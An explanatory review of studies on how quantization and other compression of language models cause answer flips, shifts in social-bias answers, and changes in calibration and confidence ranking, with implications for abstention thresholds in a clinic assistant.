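Felicio did this for 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations included simple rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, random noise and pruning, which deletes weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their choices of the next token. When the original's top two tokens had similar probabilities, the alterations reduced the margin between them about as often as they increased it. The share of choices that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. So if compression moves 5% of the probability on average, about 5% of the token choices change. Developers can use this to interpret a reported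 total variation, but it applies only to single tokens on fixed text, because in free writing one changed token can alter everything after it.

### Equal accuracy can hide many flips

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues drew attention to flips in quantized language models before most of this work, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, using chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Average accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights produced a negligible number of flips. Their count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43% on MMLU.

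The gains nearly match the losses, even though any change to a right answer is a loss and only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. This is mostly because wrong answers have smaller margins and so change more often. On MMLU, the 16-bit Llama-2-70B had an average gap of 0.76 between its top two probabilities when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

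Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Its quantized copy gets 30 of those 600 wrong and gives a different answer to 53 of the 400 that the model got wrong. If the copy picked randomly among the other three options for those 53, about 18 would become right. Dutta and colleagues found that the share that becomes right is usually higher, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half became right, the copy would gain about 26 correct answers. Its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers had changed between right and wrong.

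*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows formally that two models can have equal accuracy while getting different questions right. Compression leaves accuracy unchanged if the model gains as many correct answers as it loses, and both numbers can be large. Two models that are each right on 70% of questions might both be right on as few as 40% of them.

Real copies are much closer than that, but many of a small model's answers can change without a drop in accuracy. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and an 8-bit copy 49.5%, yet they disagreed on 15.8% of the answers. The same two copies of Qwen3-1.7B disagreed on 9.8%. Even the 8-bit copy of the smaller model differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of questions. Some of these differences come from the limited precision of 16-bit arithmetic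 rather than from quantization. Felicio found that 16-bit scores left the top two tokens exactly tied at about 1% of steps, where almost any disturbance can change the choice.

The distance between a compressed model and its original doesn't show whether compression made the model better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Some of the researchers work for ByteShape, a company that makes quantized models. Among the 17 copies closest to the original, those further away disagreed with it more often (a rank correlation of 0.94), but their scores on a set of benchmarks showed no correlation with distance (0.00).

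Someone who needs only the total number of right answers can reasonably ignore balanced flips. Dutta and colleagues accept this where the real task closely resembles the benchmark. A clinic usually needs more than the total. If its staff reviewed and approved the reference model's answers to common questions, every flip among those answers undoes part of the review. Flips may also help some people and hurt others.

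### Flips between biased and unbiased answers

A study of social bias provides the most detailed evidence on both uncertainty and the uneven effects of compression. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) made five quantized versions of each of 10 models, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits. The original models had 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The researchers gave the originals and the quantized versions about 85,000 questions from 13 bias tests and compared the answers one by one.

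For the nine tests with fixed options, Hua and colleagues took the option with the highest geometric mean of token probabilities as the model's answer. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the options' probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of answers that changed in each of three uncertainty bands on four of the tests.

| Test | Entropy above 0.66 | Entropy 0.33 to 0.66 | Entropy up to 0.33 |
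|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (ambiguous questions that nobody could answer from the text) | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens-Choices (polarizing questions asked in role-play) | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| StereoSet (choosing how a text continues) | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Jigsaw (recognizing toxic comments) | 10% | 2% | 0% |

In every row, uncertain answers changed most often. Entropy is a poor guide to the margin on BBQ, which makes BBQ look like a weaker case. Its middle band contained 70% of the answers and, by these figures, about 60% of the flips, but many of these answers, labelled moderately uncertain, must have been close to a tie. BBQ has three options, and the models gave almost no probability to the correct one, which is that the answer can't be determined. A perfect tie between the other two gives a rescaled entropy of ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63, just inside the middle band.

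These changes often did not show up in overall bias scores. On BBQ and a word-association test, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. The study's highest figure, 21%, comes from a test of multi-turn conversations in which another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each reply was harmful. That figure is less reliable, because when a person checked 200 pairs of replies from other open-ended tests, only 64% of the changes Llama Guard flagged were real.

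Hua and colleagues also report that 4-bit models show 4 to 6 times as many "behavioral changes" as 8-bit ones. Each is a significant change in the bias score for a whole test or for a category within it, such as age or religion. About 2% of these scores changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. The result supports using 8 bits where memory allows, but it doesn't mean that 4-bit models change 4 to 6 times as many individual answers.

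The effects on particular groups were much larger than the averages. On BBQ, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave biased answers more often than the original did, by 18.6 percentage points on questions about men and 17 points on questions about women. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B gave biased answers to questions about short people 14.1 points less often, but there were only 64 such questions, so this is a net change of nine answers. The largest increase and the largest decrease came from different models, so they didn't cancel each other in a single score.

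Changes also offset each other within single models. Across the five quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. Averaged over all the models, they fell by only 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 for men. A hospital that checked only the average would learn very little about the copy on its own machine.

Choosing a larger model doesn't reliably prevent this. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flip fewer answers, but in the Qwen2.5 family, the number of bias scores that changed significantly did not fall steadily with size.

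Hua and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty causes flips. They retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B on BBQ questions in two ways. One version learned to prefer "can't be determined" to the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain, and the other learned to give the two answers more equal probabilities. After they rounded both versions to 4 bits, there were more flips where uncertainty had been higher.

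The ICLR 2026 (a machine-learning conference) abstract of *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* presents this as causal evidence. However, the paper cautions in its full text that the retraining may have altered more than uncertainty, and it leaves a full causal link to future work. The experiment also used only one very small model and one test. Still, the margin argument predicts this result. Making two options more equal reduces the margin, so flips should increase unless the shifts from rounding also shrink.

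### How confident the reference was when answers flipped

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how many flips occur on questions where the reference's confidence is below 0.7, the threshold in the earlier example. For a model called Clef-flash, 16.3% of questions were below that threshold. They accounted for all the flips from an 8-bit copy in the Q8_0 format, 90% of those from a 4-bit Q4_K_M copy, and 86% of those from a copy in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format.

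Confident answers rarely changed. The NVFP4 copy changed 11 of the 18,125 answers to which the reference had given at least 90% confidence. The NVFP4 copy of a second model, with 27 billion weights, changed 28 of 19,233, or about one in 700. That rate may be tolerable for a search tool but not for a drug dose.

This pattern does not hold when compression badly damages the model. Khan and T compared compressed copies of Qwen3-0.6B with an 8-bit copy. The 6-bit copy differed most on questions where the 8-bit copy was uncertain, but the 3-bit copy, which scored 24.6%, no better than guessing, differed most on questions the 8-bit copy had answered confidently. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found a similar limit in image and text classifiers converted for use on small devices. A small margin predicted flips very well in conversions that kept their accuracy, but not in conversions that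 flipped a large share of the inputs, because those flipped confident answers too.

### How an abstention rule can catch flips

If flips fall mostly on uncertain questions, a system that abstains when it is unsure will withhold many of them. The clinic's laptop has to judge this from the compressed model's confidence, because the reference isn't available. Whether this works depends on how far the new answer leads the old one after a flip. That lead equals the relative shift in their scores minus the old margin. In the first numerical example, it was 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, which with two options gives a confidence of only 0.51, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would withhold the answer.

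A flipped answer can reach a confidence of 0.7 only if rounding raises its score by at least 0.85 relative to the original top answer's. This holds for any number of options, because the original top answer can then have a probability of at most 0.3. If all relative shifts are smaller than 0.85, the rule catches every flip. Larger shifts can produce confident flips and can also raise the confidence of answers that did not flip.

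The rule can fail. Khan, L and Misri's 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B lost accuracy but not average confidence. In Khan and T's tests, a similar 4-bit copy gave different answers from the 8-bit copy on half of all questions. When that many answers change and average confidence doesn't fall, a confidence threshold offers little protection against errors.

Abstention also has a drawback. On Clef-flash, abstaining whenever the reference's confidence was below 0.7 would have sent about one question in six to a person, including many on which the copies had not flipped.

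In a system that passes low-confidence answers to a colleague, how well confidence tracks correctness matters more than a small change in average score. A 4-bit copy that loses a point of accuracy can still pass on most of its new mistakes if it assigns low confidence to the questions it is likely to get wrong. If a copy matches the reference model's accuracy but assigns 0.95 confidence to answers that are right only half the time, the system will show those answers to the user. Neither copy's confidence signal protects against mistakes that the reference model already made with high confidence and that compression leaves unchanged.

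## Does confidence still match accuracy?

Researchers test whether quantization harms calibration by giving a full-precision model and its quantized copy the same questions and prompts, then comparing each model's confidence with its accuracy. Across studies, a 4-bit model usually assigns the true answer a slightly lower probability than the full-precision model does. Results differ on whether calibration gets worse, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

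### GPTQ at 4 bits

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison. They used GPTQ to quantize 13 open models to 4 bits: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-7B, five sizes of BLOOM and six of OPT. The models had between 125 million and 13 billion weights. The six benchmarks included school science questions, yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about everyday physical tasks (PIQA) and a test of choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag).

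To score an option, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. They reported the model's average confidence in the answer it chose and its average confidence in the true answer. The table gives the HellaSwag results for the four models with about 7 billion weights.

| Model | Chosen answer, 16 bits | Chosen answer, 4 bits | True answer, 16 bits | True answer, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
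| BLOOM-7.1B | 96.3% | 96.3% | 46.2% | 45.2% |
| OPT-6.7B | 96.5% | 96.5% | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 96.9% | 61.1% | 59.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.8% | 96.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |

Confidence in the correct answer fell significantly in all four models, and in 12 of the 13 overall, while confidence in the chosen answer hardly changed.

The models were badly overconfident before quantization. At 16 bits, Mistral-7B chose the right ending 61% of the time, with an average confidence of 97%. Much of the overconfidence probably arises because the endings are many tokens long, and multiplying the token probabilities turns small differences per token into large differences between options. On BoolQ, where the answer is one word, the same model was underconfident, with 84% accuracy and 76% confidence.

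Quantization generally raised calibration error. LLaMA-7B had one of the larger increases, from 37.8 to about 41.9 points on HellaSwag. The exceptions were mostly on BoolQ, where the smallest OPT model's error fell by 3.5 points.

Some of the reported calibration errors don't fit the usual definition of ECE, which can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On XStory, a test of choosing a story's ending, Mistral-7B had 95% confidence and 79% accuracy, so its error should be at least 16 points, but the reported value is 4.8. The true-answer figures for XStory also look wrong, because they stay at 47% to 48% for every 16-bit model while accuracy ranges from 59% to 79%. The changes in confidence on the other benchmarks are therefore better evidence than the calibration errors.

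Proskurina and colleagues also grouped the questions by the reference's confidence and found that quantization changed confidence most where the reference was unsure and least where it was nearly certain. Flips follow the same pattern, as *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) had already found in image classifiers.

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern in confidence changes. With two options, raising one score by 0.35 relative to the other lifts a confidence of 50% to 59%, but lifts 95% only to 96%. Quantization could therefore disturb the scores equally on every question and still change confidence most on the uncertain ones. The result shows where confidence is likely to move, but not that rounding does more damage inside the model on hard questions.

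### Little change on average, large drops in places

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reached a milder conclusion. They quantized Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models to 4 and 8 bits with bitsandbytes, using NF4 for the 4-bit versions. They tested the models on BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and two classification tasks, labeling comments as toxic or not and film reviews as positive or negative. The models had to answer with a single token, whose probability served as the confidence.

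Average confidence mostly changed little, though it tended to be slightly lower at 4 bits. It fell much more for a few combinations of model and dataset. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B's confidence dropped by 13% on the toxic comments and 11% on PIQA. Mistral-7B's dropped by 10% on HellaSwag, and the larger Qwen model's dropped by 6% on the film reviews.

Lower confidence can be appropriate when accuracy has also fallen. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the toxic comments fell by 14%, about as much as its confidence. When both fall by similar amounts, the gap between them barely changes, so a calibration score can still look good even though the model is much less accurate. Developers have to check accuracy as well as calibration.

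To measure calibration, Singh and Sajjad used adaptive calibration error, a relative of ECE that puts the same number of answers in every bin. The results followed no simple rule:

- Llama-2-7B got better on some datasets and worse on others at 4 bits, and was consistently better at 8 bits.
- Phi-2 stayed about the same or improved at 4 bits but became erratic at 8 bits, where it also lost 17% of its accuracy on the film reviews.
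- The Qwen models stayed the same or got worse, while Mistral-7B tended to improve.

Singh and Sajjad conclude that none of this should discourage people from using quantized models. That is reasonable as a statement about averages, but it wouldn't help someone using the 4-bit Llama-2-7B to filter toxic comments. In their review of earlier work, they also wrongly say that Proskurina and colleagues found that quantization improves calibration, when the general trend Proskurina and colleagues reported was the reverse.

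Among other broad comparisons, *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization generally worsens calibration, and Yang and colleagues found a higher ECE in 58% to 67% of their combinations of model and dataset, depending on the 4-bit method. Calibration did not get worse in the remaining 33% to 42%, so a developer can't predict the result for one model from the general trend.

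### Confidence in the true answer and in the chosen one

Some papers report that compression lowers confidence, and others that it makes models overconfident. Both can be true of the same model, because the papers measure confidence in different answers.

Suppose the reference model gives the true answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong answer 0.40, and rounding swaps the two. The model now chooses the wrong answer, but its confidence in the chosen answer is still 0.60. Across a whole test, many changes like this reduce accuracy without changing average confidence, which makes the model more overconfident.

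This happened to the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, which lost accuracy but kept its average confidence. Khan and colleagues contrast that result with Proskurina and colleagues' on these grounds. The HellaSwag figures above show the same pattern, but with much smaller changes.

Researchers can calculate a model's confidence in the true answer only because they have the answer key. The clinic's laptop has no answer key, so its threshold always applies to the model's confidence in the answer it chose. A report that a 4-bit copy is "less confident" may refer only to confidence in the true answer. In that case, the assistant may abstain no more often than before and show more wrong answers.

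Quantization sometimes lowers a model's confidence in its chosen answer, as in Singh and Sajjad's worst cases. If accuracy stays the same, this improves the calibration of an overconfident model and worsens that of an underconfident one. The same quantization can therefore improve calibration on one benchmark and worsen it on another.

### Two very small models and the order of the options

An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows how a model can lose accuracy without losing confidence. They took 300 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which are school science tests, and from MMLU and HellaSwag. They presented each question's four options in eight orders: the four rotations of the original order and the four rotations of its reverse. Within each set of four rotations, every option appears once beside each letter, so a model that chooses by content should pick A, B, C and D equally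 often.

They simulated the quantization by rounding the weights and then running the model in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. For each order, they read the probabilities of the four letters. The table gives results for a single order and for the average of four orders.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy, one order | Confidence, one order | ECE, one order | Accuracy, four orders | Confidence, four orders | ECE, four orders |
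|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49% | 0.68 | 0.18 | 55% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 49% | 0.67 | 0.18 | 55% | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 51% | 0.68 | 0.17 | 56% | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35% | 0.68 | 0.33 | 48% | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 25% | 0.77 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.24 | 71% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.24 | 71% | 0.79 | 0.08 |
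| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 68% | 0.93 | 0.24 | 72% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 62% | 0.90 | 0.28 | 67% | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 27% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 28% | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Rounding to 8 or 6 bits did almost no harm. The 6-bit copies even scored slightly higher than the originals, which Khan and colleagues could not explain and do not present as an improvement. At 4 bits, the smaller model's performance collapsed, while the larger model got only a little worse. At 3 bits, both performed close to chance, yet the smaller model was more confident than at any higher precision.

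The collapse came with a strong bias toward one letter. At 16 bits, the smaller model chose D most often, 40% of the time. At 4 bits, it chose A 78% of the time. The larger model chose B most often at 4 bits, but only 37% of the time. A model biased toward A can assign it a high probability on every question, so its confidence stays high as its accuracy falls.

One ARC-Easy question makes this concrete. It asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the options are flashlights and extra batteries, hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, and insect spray and jackets. The 16-bit model chose the flashlights in all four rotations of the original order. The 4-bit model chose A in all four, and A was the flashlights only once. (This is a deliberately clear case. Khan and colleagues took the first short ARC-Easy question that the 16-bit model always got right and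 the 4-bit model usually got wrong, but that averaging repaired.)

To average over the orders, a program assigns each letter's probability to the option listed beside it, then takes the mean for each option. For the power-failure question, the flashlights had the highest mean, at 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. The model's probabilities still contained some information about the right answer, which its preference for A had hidden.

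The same calculation corrects the confidence. A model might always give the letter A a probability of 0.70 and the other three letters 0.10 each, whatever the options are. Over four rotations, each option gets 0.70 once and 0.10 three times, which averages 0.25. The program's confidence therefore falls from 0.70 to 0.25, the correct value for a guess among four options.

For the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, averaging four orders raised accuracy by almost 13 points, cut ECE from 0.33 to 0.09, and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66. The model went from overconfident to underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.39 at 48% accuracy, so a confidence threshold chosen for single answers would now withhold too many. At 3 bits, averaging lowered ECE to 0.05, so confidence was close to accuracy, but accuracy was still only 26%, too low for the answers to be useful.

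Averaging also helped the 16-bit models, reducing the smaller one's ECE from 0.18 to 0.03. It corrects for letter preferences whether or not a model is quantized, and it helps a quantized model more when rounding has made the preference stronger.

### What four passes cost

Averaging four orders means running the model four times. Khan and colleagues measured this work by how much weight data the processor reads. One pass at 4 bits reads 0.27 times as much as one at 16 bits, so four passes read 1.06 times as much, which cancels the saving. Two passes at 6 bits read 0.78 times as much as one 16-bit pass and gave the smaller model 54% accuracy, compared with 48% for four passes at 4 bits. For anyone with enough memory for the 6-bit file, switching to it is therefore a better first step than adding passes at 4 bits.

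Khan and colleagues did not report running times, which could be far from proportional to the amount of data read. A program that runs all four orders together can read the weights once, but the processor must still do four sets of calculations. If the clinic's question comes with a long patient record, the program can save most of that work by placing the record before the options and processing it once.

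These results probably overstate what most users will see, because both models are tiny and the quantizer is the simplest one. Chance also affects how strongly a damaged copy prefers certain answer letters. As a control, Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding errors in the smaller model with random noise of the same strength, and the noise also produced a letter preference. Evening out the letters would require changing 53% of the 4-bit copy's answers, compared with 15% for one noisy copy and 37% for another.

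The experiment is still a useful warning about what can go wrong. A developer can check for the same problem with little effort by rotating the options on a few hundred questions and counting how often the model picks each letter, without knowing the right answers.

### The scoring rule can matter more than the number of bits

Two of the studies above tested Mistral-7B on HellaSwag at 4 bits and got different results. Proskurina and colleagues found no change in its confidence in the chosen answer, while Singh and Sajjad found a 10% drop. The studies used different quantizers, and one scored whole endings while the other scored a single token.

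*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) tested how much such choices matter. Three related models, each with 7 billion weights, labeled 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. The models were the base Mistral, a version trained to follow instructions, and BioMistral, which had further training on medical articles. Each ran at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

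The labels are 3 to 5 tokens long, and two common ways to score them are to add up the log probabilities of a label's tokens or to average them. Suppose a model gives two four-token labels log probabilities that add up to −2 and −6. Both methods choose the first label, but with different confidence. The sums differ by 4, which gives it a confidence of 0.98, while the averages, −0.5 and −1.5, differ by only 1, which gives it 0.73.

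The next table shows the ECE of two of the models with two different prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Sum, 16 bits | Sum, 4 bits | Average, 16 bits | Average, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | With delimiters | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| BioMistral | Plain | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-Instruct | With delimiters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Plain | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

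Going from 16 to 4 bits changed expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.04 at most, while changing the scoring rule changed it by as much as 0.27. Changing the rule also reversed which model looked better calibrated, though it changed accuracy by no more than 1.4 points.

For BioMistral, even the apparent effect of quantization depends on the rule. The 4-bit version looks better calibrated than the 16-bit version with sums and worse with averages, probably because quantization made the model's probabilities slightly flatter. That would help when summing had made the model overconfident and hurt when averaging had made it underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin draw no strong conclusions from differences this small, because they calculated no margins of error for ECE.

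They also call the whole study exploratory. An automated search chose both prompts using 100 examples from the test set, and the instruction-trained model ran without the chat format it was trained on. Even so, the reversal is large enough to matter in practice. A developer should measure calibration with the same scoring rule and prompt that the finished program will use. A published ECE for "the 4-bit version" of a model is of little use unless it was measured the same way.

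Whether to use the chat format is another such choice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from the user, and that the chat format made overconfidence worse. Khan and colleagues also left out the chat format, so their ECE values may not apply to chat assistants.

### From multiple choice to free text

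Multiple-choice tests isolate the effect of rounding well. The questions, prompt and possible answers are fixed, and the program can read a probability for every option, so a difference between the reference model and its quantized copy comes almost entirely from the weights. These experiments are therefore good evidence that quantization can disturb calibration.

Multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about the confidence a clinic's assistant would show. A clinician types a question without four options, so the model has to produce the right answer instead of recognising it, and it can be wrong in any number of ways. With no options to reorder, a program also can't correct the model's confidence by averaging over different option orders.

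When a model answers in free text, confidence computed from token probabilities also depends on wording. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.60, so the geometric mean of its token probabilities is also 0.60. If it instead writes "The capital of France is Paris", with a probability of 0.95 for each of the first five words and 0.60 for the last, the geometric mean rises to 0.88 (counting each word as one token), although the probability of "Paris" is the same. If compression makes a model wordier, its average confidence can therefore rise even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

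A free-text comparison also has to grade each copy's answers, because the reference and the copy may write different things. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in the 5-bit Q5_K_M format. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log probability of each answer's tokens. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it depends on wording in the same way. Cacioli tested how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but did not measure calibration.

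## Does confidence still separate right answers from wrong ones?

A system that abstains when its confidence is low depends mainly on whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. As the clinic example showed, a new threshold can correct for scores that have shifted but kept their order, but it can't restore a ranking that has been lost.

Khan and T's tests show that the confidence scale is easy to repair. They fitted a curve that converts the entropy of Qwen3-0.6B's answer probabilities into a chance of being right, using half of their 8,398 questions to fit it and the other half to test it. The 8-bit model's top probability had an ECE of 0.181, while the fitted confidence had an ECE of 0.032. The entropy and the fitted confidence had the same AUROC, 0.682, because the curve always falls as entropy rises and so can't change the order of any two answers.

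Ranking determines how much a system gains by abstaining. When the same model answered every test question, it was right 49.6% of the time. When it answered only the half it was most certain about, that rose to 62.3%, so its error rate fell by a quarter. Qwen3-1.7B, with an AUROC of 0.767, went from 67.9% to 85.5%, which cut its error rate by more than half. (The 95% intervals for accuracy at the 50% answer rate are about 2 points either way.)

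A new threshold can also limit errors when the ranking gets worse, but the system then answers fewer questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set separate thresholds at 16, 8 and 4 bits for three models answering school science questions. The error rate stayed below the 10% target at every precision, but the answer rate changed more with quantization, especially for Google's Gemma.

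Calibration results can't replace a test of whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured calibration (ECE) and ranking (AUROC) for 80 models and found that the two were only weakly related, if at all.

### The reliability peak at 4 bits

Ayadi and colleagues measured ranking in four base Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, at 16 bits and after quantization to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. The six main quantization methods were GPTQ, AWQ, bitsandbytes, HQQ, Quanto and AQLM, a codebook method for very low precision. Two additional methods brought the total to 63 versions, though not every method was available for every model.

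Each version answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in free text. The models wrote several answers to each question, with some randomness and a limit of 20 tokens per answer. At each step, the researchers computed the entropy of the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They averaged it over each answer, then across the answers to each question. Lower entropy counted as higher confidence.

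In one study, accuracy rose steadily with a model's total bits, while reliability peaked at moderately sized 4-bit models. "Reliability" covers AUROC and several other measures, including a Brier score that compares the probabilities of all possible tokens with the reference answer, token by token. This score therefore does not measure whether confidence in a whole answer was justified.

The peak comes from comparing different models with the same total bits. For each precision, Ayadi and colleagues fitted a curve of the form a(log B)² + b log B + c, where B is the total number of bits. At a given B, a model on the 4-bit curve has four times as many weights as one on the 16-bit curve.

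This comparison can favor 4 bits even if quantization doesn't improve ranking. At 16 bits, the 1-billion-weight model had an AUROC of 0.683 and the 3-billion-weight model 0.722. If rounding the larger model to 4 bits left its AUROC unchanged, it would have 12 billion bits in total, compared with 16 billion for the smaller model at 16 bits. It would also rank answers better, because it already did so before quantization.

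Someone choosing a model for an 8 GB card needs this equal-memory comparison. If the clinic has already tested a 16-bit model and wants to replace it with a 4-bit copy, it needs to compare those two versions to see whether rounding changes how the model ranks its answers by confidence.

The study's tables give AUROC values only for the 16-bit models, so the clinic can't use them to compare a quantized model with its original. Those comparisons appear in plots. In tests with typing errors, Ayadi and colleagues report that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in 4-bit GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ copies of the 8-billion-weight model than in the original. In further plots for Llama, Qwen3 and OPT models, 4-bit copies often matched or beat their originals. These results are encouraging, but the researchers don't give the size of the differences or test whether chance could explain them.

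Their way of choosing results also favors quantized models. For each size, the 4-bit result is the best of at least four methods, while the 16-bit result comes from the one original model. An AUROC of about 0.7 measured on 1,000 questions is uncertain by roughly 0.03 in either direction, by the standard formula. So even if several quantized copies were exactly as good as the original, the best of them would tend to score slightly higher by luck.

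The best quantization method also depended on the measure. For the three smaller models at 4 bits, GPTQ had the best AUROC but AWQ or HQQ had the best accuracy, so a developer couldn't get both from one quantized file.

The position of the peak is also uncertain, because each Llama curve has three coefficients fitted to at most four model sizes. But Ayadi and colleagues found a similar advantage for 4 bits in the OPT and Qwen3 families, which makes the equal-memory result more credible.

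### Why the largest model scored lower

The next table gives the results for the 16-bit Llama models on the original TriviaQA questions and on the same questions with 4 or 16 typing errors added to each.

| Model size | Accuracy, original | AUROC, original | Accuracy, 4 errors | AUROC, 4 errors | Accuracy, 16 errors | AUROC, 16 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33.8% | 0.683 | 19.2% | 0.636 | 7.8% | 0.578 |
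| 3 billion | 54.9% | 0.722 | 38.4% | 0.689 | 18.9% | 0.608 |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 0.715 | 51.9% | 0.691 | 28.3% | 0.640 |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 0.503 | 70.6% | 0.557 | 50.3% | 0.595 |

On the original questions, the fall in AUROC at larger sizes comes almost entirely from the 70-billion-weight model, whose entropy separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Ayadi and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which for a random ranking is about equal to accuracy. For this model the area was 0.729 and the accuracy 0.728, which is consistent with the AUROC result.

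Ayadi and colleagues don't give a cause. Averaging entropy over a whole answer may hide high uncertainty about the few words that make it right or wrong. If a model writes a wrong name in one token with an entropy of 2, then 19 routine tokens with an entropy of 0.1 each, the average is 0.195. A right answer with an entropy of 0.2 on every token would look slightly less certain. But averaging would affect the smaller models too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The largest model was also only 4 points more accurate than one with about a ninth as many weights, which suggests that the format or grading of its answers may have been a factor.

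Larger models can rank their answers better than smaller ones. In Tao and colleagues' tests of full-precision Qwen3 models, AUROC from token probabilities rose from 0.570 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.700 at 14 billion. The 8-billion-weight model was an unexplained exception at 0.572, far below both the 4- and 14-billion-weight models, so a poor result from one large model does not show that large models generally rank their answers badly.

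The low score also weakens Ayadi and colleagues' explanation of the 4-bit peak, that extra weights help more than rounding hurts. This fits accuracy, which rose with every increase in size, but it does not explain better ranking, because AUROC on the original questions did not improve beyond 3 billion weights.

### Three bits, two bits and typing errors

Quantization to 2 bits gave poor results throughout and substantially changed the models' token probabilities. The 2-bit models became more reliable as they got larger, probably because harsh rounding harms larger models less. The 4-, 8- and 16-bit models, however, had worse uncertainty estimates at the largest sizes. AQLM with additional fine-tuning was the best 2-bit method for the three smaller models.

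Token probabilities changed clearly more at 3 bits than at 4 bits, but the 3-bit change shrank as models grew from 1 to 8 billion weights. HQQ ranked answers best at every model size where 3-bit methods were compared. Ayadi and colleagues also report favorable 3-bit results for moderate-to-large Qwen3 models, so the point at which quantization becomes harmful varies by model family. When they rounded weights during training in a separate test, the 2-bit models improved considerably but still did worse than models at higher precisions.

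The researchers also tested 15 kinds of change that people make when typing, none of them meant to alter a question's meaning. Nine changed characters, with examples including "Frence" for "France", swapped letters, digits in place of letters and stray emoji. Six changed words, with examples including a missing filler word, an added "rofl" and a word in another language.

Errors in the questions reduced accuracy much more than they affected ranking. With four errors per question, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy fell by 17 points but its AUROC by only 0.024. The largest model's AUROC rose as the questions got worse, though it remained low.

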